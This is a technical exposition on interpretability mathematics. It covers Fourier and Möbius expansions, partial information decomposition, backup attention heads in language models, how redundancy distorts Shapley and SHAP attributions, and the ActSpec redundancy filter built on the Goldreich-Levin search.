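The three-bit function needs eight terms because parities are an awkward language for it. Let b_i be 1 when x_i is +1 and 0 when x_i is -1. The product of the b_i in a group equals 1 only when every bit in the group is on, so it computes a logical AND. The expansion of a function in these products is its Möbius expansion, and the coefficient of a group S is

m(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (-1)^(|S|-|T|) f(T),

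where f(T) is the output when exactly the bits in T are on. The three-bit function is simply b1b2b3, a single term with coefficient 1. The parity x1x2x3 has the opposite problem. It is one Fourier term, but substituting x_i = 2b_i - 1 turns it into

8b1b2b3 - 4(b1b2 + b1b3 + b2b3) + 2(b1 + b2 + b3) - 1,

which has eight Möbius terms. Both expansions are exact, and neither function is more complicated than the other in any absolute sense.

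*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues) describes Möbius terms as easy to interpret and Fourier terms as hard to interpret, but notes that the Möbius basis is not orthogonal. Errors in the outputs therefore grow when they pass into the Möbius coefficients, which is why *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses Fourier terms to explain language models. With 20 bits and an independent error of about 0.01 in each output, the Möbius coefficient of the full group is a signed sum of 1,048,576 outputs and has an error of about 10. Each Fourier coefficient is a signed average of the same outputs and has an error of about 0.00001. An AND of all 20 bits has a Möbius coefficient of 1, which would be too small to detect given that error, whereas the Fourier coefficient of 1 for a parity of all 20 bits would be easy to detect.

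Redundancy remains when the function is written with AND-type products instead of Fourier terms. On the observed inputs of the four-point example, b3, b4 and b3b4 agree in every row, so an analyst still cannot choose between them. The 32 possible AND-type products produce only five different lists of values across the four rows, and 20 of them equal 1 in the first row and 0 in the other three. The Möbius expansion of the projected function has 13 non-zero terms, compared with eight in its Fourier expansion. All 13 contain b5, which never changes in the observed inputs, because the projection sets the function to zero wherever X5 is off. The largest coefficient, 4, belongs to the product of all five variables.

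### Redundant and synergistic information

In information theory, "redundancy" also describes what several variables reveal about a target. The basic quantity is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts: redundant information, available from either source; information unique to the first; information unique to the second; and synergistic information, available only from both together. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) use letters as an example. Two copies of the same plain message are redundant, while an encrypted message and a second letter explaining how to decrypt it are synergistic, because neither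 is any use alone.

Writing Red, Uni1, Uni2 and Syn for the four parts, X1 and X2 for the sources and T for the target, the decomposition requires

I(X1;T) = Red + Uni1,
I(X2;T) = Red + Uni2,
I(X1,X2;T) = Red + Uni1 + Uni2 + Syn.

There are three equations for four unknown parts, so we have to define one part separately. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and no consensus. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that no definition can give the parts all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: they are non-negative, they keep their values when we relabel the outcomes, and they obey the chain rule. Under the chain rule, the information about a target made of two variables equals the information about the first variable plus the information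 about the second given the first.

The logical AND of two independent, evenly balanced bits, X1 and X2, illustrates the parts. The output is on in one case out of four, so its uncertainty is 0.811 bits, and knowing both inputs removes all of it. The output is off whenever X1 is off, and equals X2 when X1 is on. Knowing only X1 therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty and provides 0.311 bits, and the same holds for X2. *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (2015) reports that three definitions all divide the total into 0.311 redundant bits, 0.5 synergistic bits and no unique information.

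### How the parts relate to Fourier coefficients

*Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions* (Makkeh, Theis and Vicente, 2020) connects this decomposition to the Fourier spectrum. Its exact result for general gates covers two-input functions with ±1 outputs and independent, evenly balanced inputs. The argument uses the influence of each input, which is the sum of the squared coefficients of all groups that contain that input. For a function with ±1 outputs, this equals the probability that flipping the input flips the output.

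Hold X2 fixed. Either the output changes with X1, in which case learning X1 provides one bit, or it does not, in which case learning X1 provides nothing. On average, then, the information that X1 adds once X2 is known equals the influence of X1. In the decomposition, this added information is Uni1 + Syn. So

f̂({1})² + f̂({1,2})² = Uni1 + Syn,
f̂({2})² + f̂({1,2})² = Uni2 + Syn.

By Parseval's identity, the three squared coefficients in these equations add up to 1 - m², where m is the average output. Solving the three equations gives the theorem:

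f̂({1})² = 1 - m² - Syn - Uni2,
f̂({2})² = 1 - m² - Syn - Uni1,
f̂({1,2})² = 2 Syn + Uni1 + Uni2 + m² - 1.

For AND, m² is 1/4 and the synergy is 1/2, so all three squares equal 1/4. The table compares AND with exclusive-or and a function that copies X1.

| Function | Red | Uni1 | Uni2 | Syn | f̂({1})² | f̂({2})² | f̂({1,2})² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
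| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pair's squared coefficient matches the synergy for exclusive-or but not for AND, so a pair coefficient does not measure synergy. Redundant information does not appear in the formulas. It has only an indirect effect, because the four parts must add up to the output's uncertainty, which depends on m. The formulas use only the sums Uni1 + Syn and Uni2 + Syn, which the probabilities fully determine, so the theorem holds whichever of the disputed definitions is used.

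For three inputs, Makkeh and colleagues prove only upper and lower bounds on the squared coefficients of a general function. They conjecture that the decomposition determines these squares exactly, having checked every three-input function under one definition and found no counterexample. For monotone functions, where switching an input on can never switch the output off, the squares can be recovered exactly because each single-input coefficient equals that input's influence. But the published formulas for this case contain an error. For majority of three, they give -1/4 as the squared coefficient of each pair, which is impossible for a square. Solving the equations again gives 0.

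None of this applies to projected functions, whose inputs are usually dependent. On the observed rows of the four-point example, X3 and X4 each provide the full bit of information about the output, so Red is 1 and the other three parts are 0. Putting these values into the two-input theorem gives a squared coefficient of -1 for {3,4}.

### Two meanings of redundancy

Correlated parities are redundant whatever the output is, whereas redundant information is always about a particular output, and either can occur without the other. For AND with independent inputs, all four input combinations occur and every pair of different parities is uncorrelated, yet the inputs have 0.311 bits of redundant information about the output. If the four-point example keeps its inputs but has X1 as the output, X3 and X4 are still exact duplicates, but neither provides any information about X1, so their redundant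 information is zero.

*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) named two ways in which redundant information can arise. Source redundancy is already present as a dependence between the inputs, while mechanistic redundancy comes from the function itself. In the AND gate, either input being off forces the output off, so the two inputs can provide the same information about the output even though they are independent. According to *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017), every method of measuring partial information finds some redundancy in this gate. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) varies the correlation between the inputs. None of the redundancy comes from the sources when the inputs are independent, but all of it, one full bit, does when they are always equal. Redundancy between parities is therefore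 more like source redundancy than mechanistic redundancy.

The decomposition can also distinguish redundancy from synergy where the projected coefficients are equal. In the four-point example, X3 and X4 are purely redundant about the output, and X1 and X2 are purely synergistic because the output is their product, but the projected coefficients of {3}, {4} and {1,2} are all 1/8. With three sources, the decomposition has a separate part for information available either from X3 or from X1 and X2 jointly, and under a non-negative definition this part contains the whole bit. But the number of parts grows very quickly. Matthias and colleagues give it as a Dedekind number minus two, which is 18 for three sources and 7,579 for five, whereas a function of five inputs has 32 Fourier coefficients.

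Many explanation methods assign one signed score to each pair of features and treat a positive score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, show how this fails on the exclusive-or of three random bits. Some methods give every pair a score of zero, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of +1/4 or -1/4. They propose measuring how much a feature reduces the prediction error in different contexts. In this example, adding a bit reduces the error only when the other two are already present, and the error then falls from 1/2 to 0. Each bit therefore gets a synergy of 1/2, with no unique or redundant part. A single Fourier coefficient also describes this function correctly if all eight inputs occur.

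### Two parts that can do the same job

A network can also have functional back-up, where two parts can each produce a result, so removing one of them changes little. The simplest model is an OR of two independent inputs. With on coded as +1 and off as -1, its expansion is (1 + x1 + x2 - x1x2)/2. When both inputs are on, switching off either one has no effect, but switching off both changes the output. But no parities are redundant, because all four input combinations occur and so determine the four coefficients uniquely.

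Two inputs that are always equal create a different problem. In the table below, only the first two rows would then occur.

| X1 | X2 | OR | AND | Copy of X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + |
| − | − | − | − | − |
| + | − | + | − | + |
| − | + | + | − | − |

The three functions are identical on those two rows. Only the OR has a back-up for each input when both are on. The AND requires both inputs, and X2 has no effect in the copy. Redundancy between parities depends on which inputs occur, while back-up depends on the function's output on inputs that may never occur. Finding back-up usually requires intervening on the network, for example by ablating a part (removing its contribution) and measuring the change in the output.

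In practice the two problems often appear together. Parts of a network that do the same job on the same input tend to be active at the same time, which also makes their parities redundant. A back-up that stays dormant throughout the data is even harder to analyse. Like X5, it never changes, so its parity is constant whether or not it would ever take over.

### Evidence from language models

Most of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". Researchers measure its preference as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, searched GPT-2 small for connections that combine like AND, OR and addition. Removing one connection of an OR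 gate had little effect, so standard searches, which look for connections whose removal has a large effect, miss part or all of such gates. The OR gates almost exclusively joined components with the same function, as expected of back-ups.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect on the same model and task. Removing the three attention heads that mainly write the correct name lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known back-up heads compensated for much of the loss, as their combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both sets together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

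They also prove that measurements of a single component in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant back-up from an irrelevant part. They instead measure how much a component's effect grows after the main heads are removed. This growth equals a sum of Möbius terms, in which a bit is set when its component is removed. In the OR example with both inputs on, removing either input changes the output by 0 and removing both changes it by 2, so the whole effect is one Möbius term of 2 for the pair. Ranking heads by this growth placed a known back-up above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method using only the intact model.

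Aghilar and colleagues studied ten heads on this task and enumerated all 1,024 combinations. A head that detects repeated words and one that continues earlier patterns had an average redundancy score of 0.226 and no synergy. In other pairs, the heads depended on each other. For example, the pattern-continuing head and the heads that suppress the repeated name had a synergy score of 0.383 and a redundancy of only 0.003.

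Researchers disagree about whether some components become active only after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition already active in the intact model. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. They varied the strength of a key signal from its normal value to that of the opposite answer, rather than deleting it, and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict. A component that switched on only after damage should show a threshold. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable straight-line response, and 52 of these pushed against the signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test showed the same straight-line response, and all seven opposed the signal.

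This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those components. The back-up heads in Gong and colleagues' experiment were also partly active before any removal, contributing 0.57. But the back-ups still matter, because the logit difference fell by a further 0.57 when Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the known back-ups at their normal outputs.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, find both effects and show that their strength varies with model size. They removed enough of the name-retrieving heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution in each of six Pythia models. The 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. Much of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the correct answer. These subtracted about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2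 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression to release. The large model still had working back-ups. When the researchers prevented selected heads from responding to somewhat heavier damage, it lost a further 0.30 logits.

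## What redundancy does to feature attributions

Attribution methods assign each feature a number for its share in a model's output. Short formulas compute the most common attributions from a function's Fourier coefficients, so redundancy among the coefficients carries over to the attributions. In the four-point example, several of these formulas give X5 a nonzero attribution, even though X5 never changes.

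### From coefficients to attributions

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains language models by masking parts of an input, and lists formulas for ten attribution scores. Its coding amounts to +1 for a masked feature and -1 for a kept one. The attributions therefore start from the input with every feature at +1, all masked, and measure what happens as features flip to -1. Below, F(S) is the Fourier coefficient of the group S.

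The Banzhaf value of feature i is the average change in output when i flips, taken over all settings of the other features. A parity without i does not change. A parity with i changes by -2 times the product of its other members, and this averages to zero unless i is the only member. So

Banzhaf value of i = -2F({i}).

The Shapley value flips the features one at a time until all are at -1, records the change in output when i flips, and averages this change over all possible orders. Along the way, the parity of a group S starts at 1 and switches sign each time one of its members flips. The first member to flip changes it by -2, the second by +2, and so on. Feature i is equally likely to be in any position among the members of S. If S has an even number of members, the changes average to zero, and if it has an odd number, they average to -2/|S|. So

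Shapley value of i = -2 Σ F(S)/|S|, over the odd-sized groups S that contain i.

The influence of variable i is the sum of F(S)² over all groups S that contain i, and it needs no starting point. For a real-valued function, it equals a quarter of the average squared change in output when i is flipped, taken over all inputs. Reing and colleagues use influence as the true importance of each variable when they test attribution methods on a known function.

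SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, explains the output at one input x by comparing it with the average output, filling in missing features at random. Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, proves that when features are independent, SHAP divides each term of the Fourier expansion equally among the features in its group. If each bit is also equally likely to take either value, the SHAP value of feature i is the sum of F(S)χ_S(x)/|S| over all groups S that contain i.

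### Scores for the projected four-point example

The projected function g has a coefficient of 1/8 on each of eight groups: {3}, {4}, {1,2}, {1,2,3,4}, and the same four with 5 added. Two of these groups, {3} and {4}, are single variables, so the Banzhaf value is -2/8 = -0.25 for X3 and X4 and 0 for the others. The Shapley value depends on the groups of odd size, which are {3}, {4}, {1,2,5} and {1,2,3,4,5}. It is -2 × 1/8 × (1 + 1/5) = -0.30 for X3 and -2 × 1/8 × (1/3 + 1/5) = -0.133 for X1. Each variable belongs to four of the eight groups, so each has an influence of 4 × (1/8)² = 1/16.

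| Score | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0 | 0 | -0.25 | -0.25 | 0 |
| Shapley, from all +1 to all -1 | -0.133 | -0.133 | -0.300 | -0.300 | -0.133 |
| Influence | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| SHAP at the all-ones input | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.192 |

The Shapley values add up to -1 because g falls from 1 at the starting input to 0 at the final input, where all five variables are -1. The final input never occurs in the data, so its 0 is a filler value. The constant X5 also gets its score from filler values. X5 flips first in a fifth of the orders, which changes the output from an observed 1 to a filler 0, and its flips in the other orders only partly offset this.

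In the SHAP row, X5 even ranks above X1 and X2. This happens because g is the average of eight parities, each of which fits the four observed rows perfectly. SHAP values are linear in the function, so each feature's score for g is the average of its scores for the eight parities. X5 appears in four of them, so its score is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5)/8 = 0.192. None of the eight parities has the scores in the table. For example, a model that computed X3 would have a score of 1 for X3 and 0 for the other features.

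Scores for pairs have the same defect. In Butler and colleagues' list, the Shapley interaction score of a pair is 4 times the sum of F(S)/(|S| - 1) over the even-sized groups that contain the pair. This gives 2/3 to X1 and X2, whose product matches the output, but also 1/2 to X3 and X5, although a constant cannot interact with anything in the data.

Influence fails more completely, because here it contains no information about which variables the output depends on. No two of the four observed inputs differ in only one variable, so flipping any single bit of an observed input gives an unobserved input, and the output changes from 1 or -1 to 0. For each variable, this affects the four observed inputs and their four neighbours. The change always has size 1, so half of it, squared, is 1/4. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the influence of each variable is 8/32 × 1/4 = 1/16. It would be the same if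 the output on the four observed inputs were X1, or always 1, because influence here measures only the change to 0 outside the observed set.

In any projected function, if no two observed patterns differ only in variable i, the influence of i is exactly half the sum of all squared coefficients, whatever the outputs are. A constant variable always meets this condition. Suppose we add a fourth variable that is always 1 to the three-variable majority function and observe all eight combinations of the other three. The projected influence is then 1/4 for each of the three original variables and also 1/4 for the constant. In a wide layer, few patterns are likely to differ in exactly one neuron, so nearly all neurons could have similar influence.

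### Shapley values from observed inputs only

We can avoid using unobserved inputs by averaging only over the data. For a set A of known features, let v(A) be the average output over the observed inputs that match the input being explained on A. Shapley values computed from v use conditional expectations.

At the all-ones input of the four-point example, v is 0 when no feature is known, because the four outputs cancel. Knowing either X3 or X4 leaves the first and last rows, which both have output 1. Knowing only X1 or only X2 leaves one output of 1 and one of -1, but knowing both leaves just the first row. Knowing X5 rules out no rows. So v(A) is 1 if A contains X3, X4 or both X1 and X2, and 0 otherwise.

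X3 gets the credit in an order if it comes before X4 and before X1 and X2 are both known. Without X5, there are 24 orders. X3 comes first in six of them and second, after X1 or X2, in four, so it gets 10/24 = 5/12. By symmetry, X4 also gets 5/12. X1 gets the credit only in the two orders where X2 comes first and X1 second, so it gets 2/24 = 1/12, as does X2. X5 gets 0.

These values are easier to defend than the ones from the projected spectrum, but they depend only on the four rows, so they are the same for every model that fits those rows. If the model computes X3, X4 still gets 5/12 even though the model does not use it. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) describes how Shapley effects, which divide up the explained variance, likewise give a positive share to a variable that is not in the function because it is correlated with one that is.

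The alternative is to set features independently of one another and query the model. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), this measures how the prediction would change if we forced a feature to another value, whereas the conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes once we observe the feature. For a model that computes X3, setting features independently would correctly give X4 zero attribution, but it requires the model's outputs on unobserved inputs, which not all researchers trust.

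Morales also proves a stability result: two models have similar SHAP values if they are close on average, where the average is over independent features. This does not guarantee similar SHAP values for models that agree on the data, because they can be far apart under that average. For example, the functions X3 and X4 agree on all four observed inputs but disagree on 16 of the 32 possible ones.

Conditional averages also become hard to estimate as the number of features grows. With 1,000 random patterns on 100 neurons, knowing the values of 15 neurons rules out every pattern except the explained one about 97% of the time. When that happens, v(A) equals the explained output regardless of which 15 neurons are in A. So practical methods must model the conditional distributions instead of counting matches. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that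 two current software packages provide such estimates, but without confidence intervals that have established guarantees.

### From a large coefficient to joint use

Butler and colleagues use "Fourier coefficient" and "interaction" interchangeably. This is reasonable in their setting, because they draw masks uniformly from all combinations and query the model on each. For a projected function, the step from a coefficient to an interaction needs three premises:

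1. The projected function has a large coefficient on the group S.
2. This coefficient is large because the model's own coefficient on S is large.
3. A model with a non-zero coefficient on S uses the members of S jointly.

We can check the first premise by calculation. The third is a theorem if "jointly" means that the model cannot be written as a sum of functions that each ignore at least one member of S. A function that ignores variable i has a coefficient of zero on every group containing i, so a sum of functions that each ignore some member of S has a coefficient of zero on S.

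The second premise fails under redundancy because the projected coefficient on S includes contributions from other groups. If the model in the four-point example computes X3, its own coefficient on the group of all five variables is 0, so the projected coefficient of 1/8 on that group comes entirely from {3}.

The projected function g uses all five variables jointly, because it is non-zero only where X5 is 1 and X3, X4 and X1X2 agree. The spectrum therefore describes g correctly. The mistake is to treat a restriction on which inputs occur in the data as part of the model's computation.

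A model can also use a term whose projected coefficient is zero. The model X3 + X1 - X2X3 also fits the four rows, because X1 equals X2X3 on all of them. Its coefficient on {1} is 1, but the projected coefficient there is 0.

If the projected coefficient on S is non-zero, the model must still have a non-zero coefficient on at least one group whose parity is correlated with χ_S, though not necessarily on S. In the four-point example, there are eight such groups, and each contains X3, X4 or both X1 and X2, so the model must use X3, or X4, or X1 and X2 jointly. The same alternatives make v(A) equal to 1, so the conditional Shapley values divide the credit among possible explanations rather than assigning it all to one.

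### Separating interaction from dependence

Even with plenty of data, a single score per feature mixes two effects. Features can interact, so that they predict more together than separately, or they can be dependent, so that one partly replaces another. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) introduces a decomposition called DIP to separate the two.

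They measure the predictive power v(S) of a set of features as the variance of the best prediction of the target Y from those features. (This v is an average over the whole dataset, unlike the one above, which concerns a single input.) For two groups J and K, the cooperative impact is

Ψ = v(J and K together) - v(J) - v(K).

In the four-point example, Ψ is 1 for the synergistic pair X1 and X2 and -1 for the redundant pair X3 and X4. The sign matches the mechanism here, but in general synergy and redundancy can offset each other.

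To separate them, König and colleagues find the best prediction of the form a_J + a_K, where a_J uses only the features in J and a_K only those in K. The part of the full prediction that this sum leaves over is the pure interaction h. They prove that

Ψ = Var(h) - [Var(E(a_J | K)) + Var(E(a_K | J)) + 2Cov(a_J, a_K)].

The first term is the interaction surplus, the predictive power that no sum of separate effects can provide. The bracketed expression is the effect of dependence. Its two variances measure how well each group can predict the other's part, and the covariance measures whether the two parts tend to rise and fall together.

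In one of their examples, the effects of interaction and dependence cancel. Let X1 and X2 be normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let Y = X1 + X2 + √6·X1X2. Each feature alone explains half the variance of Y, and both together explain all of it, so Ψ is 0. The values are the same for Y = X1 + X2 with independent features, where there is neither interaction nor dependence. In the first case, interaction adds 0.26 of the variance and dependence removes the same amount (0.07 + 0.19). Scores that use only the predictive power of feature subsets, such as Shapley effects, therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

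The sign of Ψ can also mislead. In two further examples, König and colleagues predict exam points from two yes-or-no features.

| Exam points | How often the two features match | v(1) | v(2) | v(both) | Interaction surplus | Effect of dependence on Ψ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × (X1 or X2) - 1 | 75% | 9 | 9 | 15 | 3 | -6 | -3 |
| 4X1 + 2X2 | 25% | 2.25 | 0 | 3 | 0 | +0.75 | +0.75 |

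The first row has a negative total even though it contains a real interaction, while the second has a positive total and no interaction. In the second row, X1 stands for doing homework and X2 for attending a review session, and students who did the homework tend to skip the session. Attending adds two points, but students who attend have usually lost four by not doing the homework. The average score is therefore the same with and without attendance, and the benefit of attending appears only when X1 is also known.

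König and colleagues found similar patterns in real data. They used leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) scores, which measure how much predictive power a model loses when it is refitted without one feature. On 6,496 wines with ten chemical measurements, citric acidity had a LOCO score near zero, although it was one of the best single predictors of quality. It shared most of its information with volatile acidity. Residual sugar had a high score but predicted quality poorly on its own. Its correlation with quality was only -0.03 overall, but averaged 0.17 among wines of similar density. Sugar and density rise together but have opposite effects on quality, and the review-session example has the same structure.

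In a dataset of house prices in 20,433 Californian districts, longitude and latitude had the highest LOCO scores, mostly because of their interactions with other features. Income and proximity to the ocean were useful on their own, but had low scores because other features carried the same information. Someone who looked only at the LOCO scores would have misjudged features in both datasets.

In the four-point example, LOCO gives every variable a score of 0 because the remaining four always determine the output. DIP is more informative, attributing the Ψ of -1 for X3 and X4 entirely to dependence and the Ψ of 1 for X1 and X2 entirely to interaction. But König and colleagues' guarantee that a_J and a_K are unique applies to discrete data only when every value of one group occurs with every value of the other. X3 and X4 violate this condition because they always match, so the best sum could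 be X3, X4 or any mixture cX3 + (1 - c)X4. The two variances in the bracket then add up to c² + (1 - c)², and the covariance term is 2c(1 - c). They total 1 for any c, so the overall effect of dependence is well defined, but its division between the two terms is arbitrary.

König and colleagues aim to explain relationships in the data, not the workings of a particular model. DIP gives the same decomposition for any two models that agree on the observed inputs, so it cannot show whether a network computes X3 or X4.

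### Work from 2026

In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) split a model into effects of single features and groups of features, then divide each group's effect equally among its members. When two bits are always equal, they call expressing the output through one rather than the other an arbitrary "attribution choice". They trace this ambiguity to which inputs occur, so any decomposition of this type has the same problem on sparse data.

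The test case has five variables, where X3 is an exact copy of X2 and X5 is always 1, and the model is the sign of X1 - X2 + 0.5X3. The method correctly gives X5 a score of 0. It also gives X3 a score of 0, although X3 appears in the formula, because the procedure considers variables in numerical order and reaches X2 first. In our four-point example, the same procedure would give X3 a score of 1 at the all-ones input. Swapping the labels of X3 and X4 would give that entire score to the other variable, and expressing the output through X1X2 would give X1 and X2 a score of 1/2 each.

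How much this matters in practice is less clear. In earlier work, Ferrere and colleagues compared attributions from their generalised Fourier expansion with SHAP values for tree-based models on six real datasets, several with strongly dependent features. The ten most important features had very similar rankings and scores under both methods, which suggests that dependence does not always distort a ranking. But the researchers had removed constant features beforehand, and two methods can agree even when both divide credit between duplicate features in a way that does not match the model.

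*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) reports mixed results from simulations of survival models. In one scenario, with feature correlations of 0.5 and 0.9, the method credited part of an interaction between two features to only one of them. In another, it assigned the interaction correctly even at high correlations. When there was no interaction, correlation made little difference.

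Conditioning on observed features can also create associations. *cc-Shapley* (2026) discusses a feature that is unrelated to the target until we condition on a third variable that both affect. Conditional Shapley methods can then give the feature a misleading score. The paper proposes intervening on the context variables instead of conditioning on them, which requires knowledge of the causal structure.

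*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative interaction score can mean either that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. Separate scores for the different mechanisms avoid some of this confusion. Aghilar and colleagues, whose test on exclusive-or showed the limits of signed pair scores, define three scores for each feature. All three are based on the feature's gain, which is the reduction in prediction error when we add it to a set of known features. Uniqueness is the smallest gain over all such sets. Redundancy is the gain of the feature alone minus the smallest gain, and synergy is the largest gain minus the gain of the feature alone.

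If we calculate the gains from conditional averages on the four observed rows, X3 and X4 each have a redundancy of 1, X1 and X2 each have a synergy of 1, and X5 has zero uniqueness, redundancy and synergy. Aghilar and colleagues' method instead fills in missing features from a background distribution and queries the model. If the background consists of independent, balanced bits and the model computes X3, all of X3's score would be uniqueness and X4 would score zero. The results differ because conditional averages reflect which features are interchangeable in the data, while Aghilar and colleagues' method measures which features this particular model uses.

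## Filtering redundant variables: the Activation Spectroscopy method

Reing and colleagues try to remove redundancy earlier, during the search for large coefficients. Their method, Activation Spectroscopy (ActSpec), adds a correlation test to a standard search algorithm that keeps variables out of a group if they repeat what its members already provide. In the four-point example, this cuts the eight equal coefficients to three.

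### The Goldreich-Levin search

Goldreich and Levin developed the underlying algorithm for cryptography, as part of a proof that certain random-looking bits are hard to predict. Kushilevitz and Mansour published a similar algorithm in 1991 for learning unknown functions. Rubinfeld and Peng (2026) describe it in *Lecture 18* as an exhaustive search with good pruning. Given a threshold τ, the algorithm lists every group whose coefficient has a size of at least τ and no group whose coefficient has a size below τ/2. Because it works from samples, these guarantees hold only with high probability.

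The search starts with all 2^n groups in one bucket. It splits this bucket into groups with X1 and groups without it, then splits each new bucket on X2, and so on. After k rounds, the groups in a bucket contain the same variables from the first k and differ only in the rest. After n rounds, each bucket contains a single group.

Without pruning, this would produce 2^n buckets. To avoid that, the search estimates each bucket's weight, which is the sum of the squared coefficients of its groups. Squares are never negative, so a bucket that weighs less than τ² cannot contain a coefficient of size τ or larger, and the search can discard it. O'Donnell sets the cut-off at τ²/2, which allows for an error of up to τ²/4 in each estimate. For a function with ±1 outputs, all the squared coefficients sum to 1, so at most 4/τ² buckets can remain at once. With 100 variables and τ = 1/2, that means at most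 16 buckets, 1,600 splits and 3,200 weight estimates, compared with about 10^30 possible groups.

The search can estimate a bucket's weight without computing the coefficients inside it. Let S be the variables that all the bucket's groups share among the first k. Write an input as (y, z), where y contains the first k values and z the others. If we hold z fixed and average f(y,z)χ_S(y) over all y, the only terms of the Fourier expansion that survive belong to groups in the bucket. Squaring the result and averaging over z gives the sum of their squared coefficients, by Parseval's identity. A squared average is also the average product of two independent draws, so

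weight = average of f(y,z)χ_S(y) · f(y′,z)χ_S(y′),

where y, y′ and z are all random. Each draw requires two inputs that have the same values for the last n - k variables and independent values for the first k.

### Adding the redundancy filter

ActSpec uses the same buckets but checks each variable before adding it to a group. It measures the correlation, on the observed inputs, between the new variable and every parity of the variables already in the group, and rejects the variable if any correlation is large. These parities include the parity of the empty set, which is constant, so ActSpec also rejects variables that never change.

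The table shows both searches on the projected function of the four-point example, with τ = 1/8 and exact weights. Each entry lists the variables chosen so far in a surviving bucket.

| After the split on | Plain search | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | ∅, {1} | ∅, {1} |
| X2 | ∅, {1,2} | ∅, {1,2} |
| X3 | ∅, {3}, {1,2}, {1,2,3} | ∅, {3}, {1,2} |
| X4 | {3}, {4}, {1,2}, {1,2,3,4} | {3}, {4}, {1,2} |
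| X5 | The same four, and each with 5 added | {3}, {4}, {1,2} |

At the third split, the filter blocks X3 from joining {1,2} because X3 equals X1X2 in every row. At the fourth, it blocks X4 from joining {3} or {1,2} for the same reason. X5 is constant, so it cannot join any group. The filter therefore removes the misleading five-variable coefficient and the copies that differ only in X5. It also saves a lot of time in a layer with dead neurons, because the plain search would have to list every copy they create.

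Three groups remain, although Reing and colleagues say they aim to find groups that no simpler collection of variables can replace. X3 can replace {1,2}. The filter misses this because it compares a new variable only with members of the same group, so it never compares X1X2 with X3, or X3 with X4. Comparing the accepted groups with one another at the end would reveal both duplicates. A preference for small groups would then eliminate {1,2}, but the choice between X3 and X4 would still be arbitrary.

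### What the filter accepts

The order in which the search considers variables does not affect which groups can pass an exact filter. Multiplying a new variable by a parity of earlier ones gives another parity, so the tests together cover every non-empty subset of the final group. A group passes if each subset's parity averages to zero on the observed set. By the uniqueness of the Fourier expansion, this happens only when every combination of values of the group's variables occurs equally often.

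This condition is strict and can reject a real interaction, because the filter tests whether inputs are correlated with each other, and correlated inputs can still interact. For example, for the six balanced strings of four bits with output x1x2, the correct group is {1,2}, but any two bits have a correlation of -1/3. A filter that rejects correlations of this size would reject {1,2} along with every other pair and return none of the groups that explain the output.

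The filter can also reject single neurons. A neuron that is on in only 10% of the observed patterns has a correlation of -0.8 with the constant parity. A filter that rejects correlations this large would exclude the neuron even if the output depended on nothing else. A filter lenient enough to admit it would also admit a pair of balanced neurons that agree in nearly 90% of patterns. Subtracting each neuron's average before measuring correlations would separate these cases, but the parities would no longer be the ones in the Fourier expansion.

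A group of k variables has 2^k parities to check, so ActSpec estimates the sum of their squared correlations with the new variable and requires it to be below a second threshold, γ. As with the bucket weights, it takes pairs of observed inputs that agree on the group's variables and averages the product of their values for the new variable. If the group's variables are balanced and independent, this average equals the sum, which is 1 when they determine the new variable and 0 when they provide no information about it. Suitable pairs are easy to find for small groups. With three balanced, independent variables, about one pair in eight agrees on all of them.

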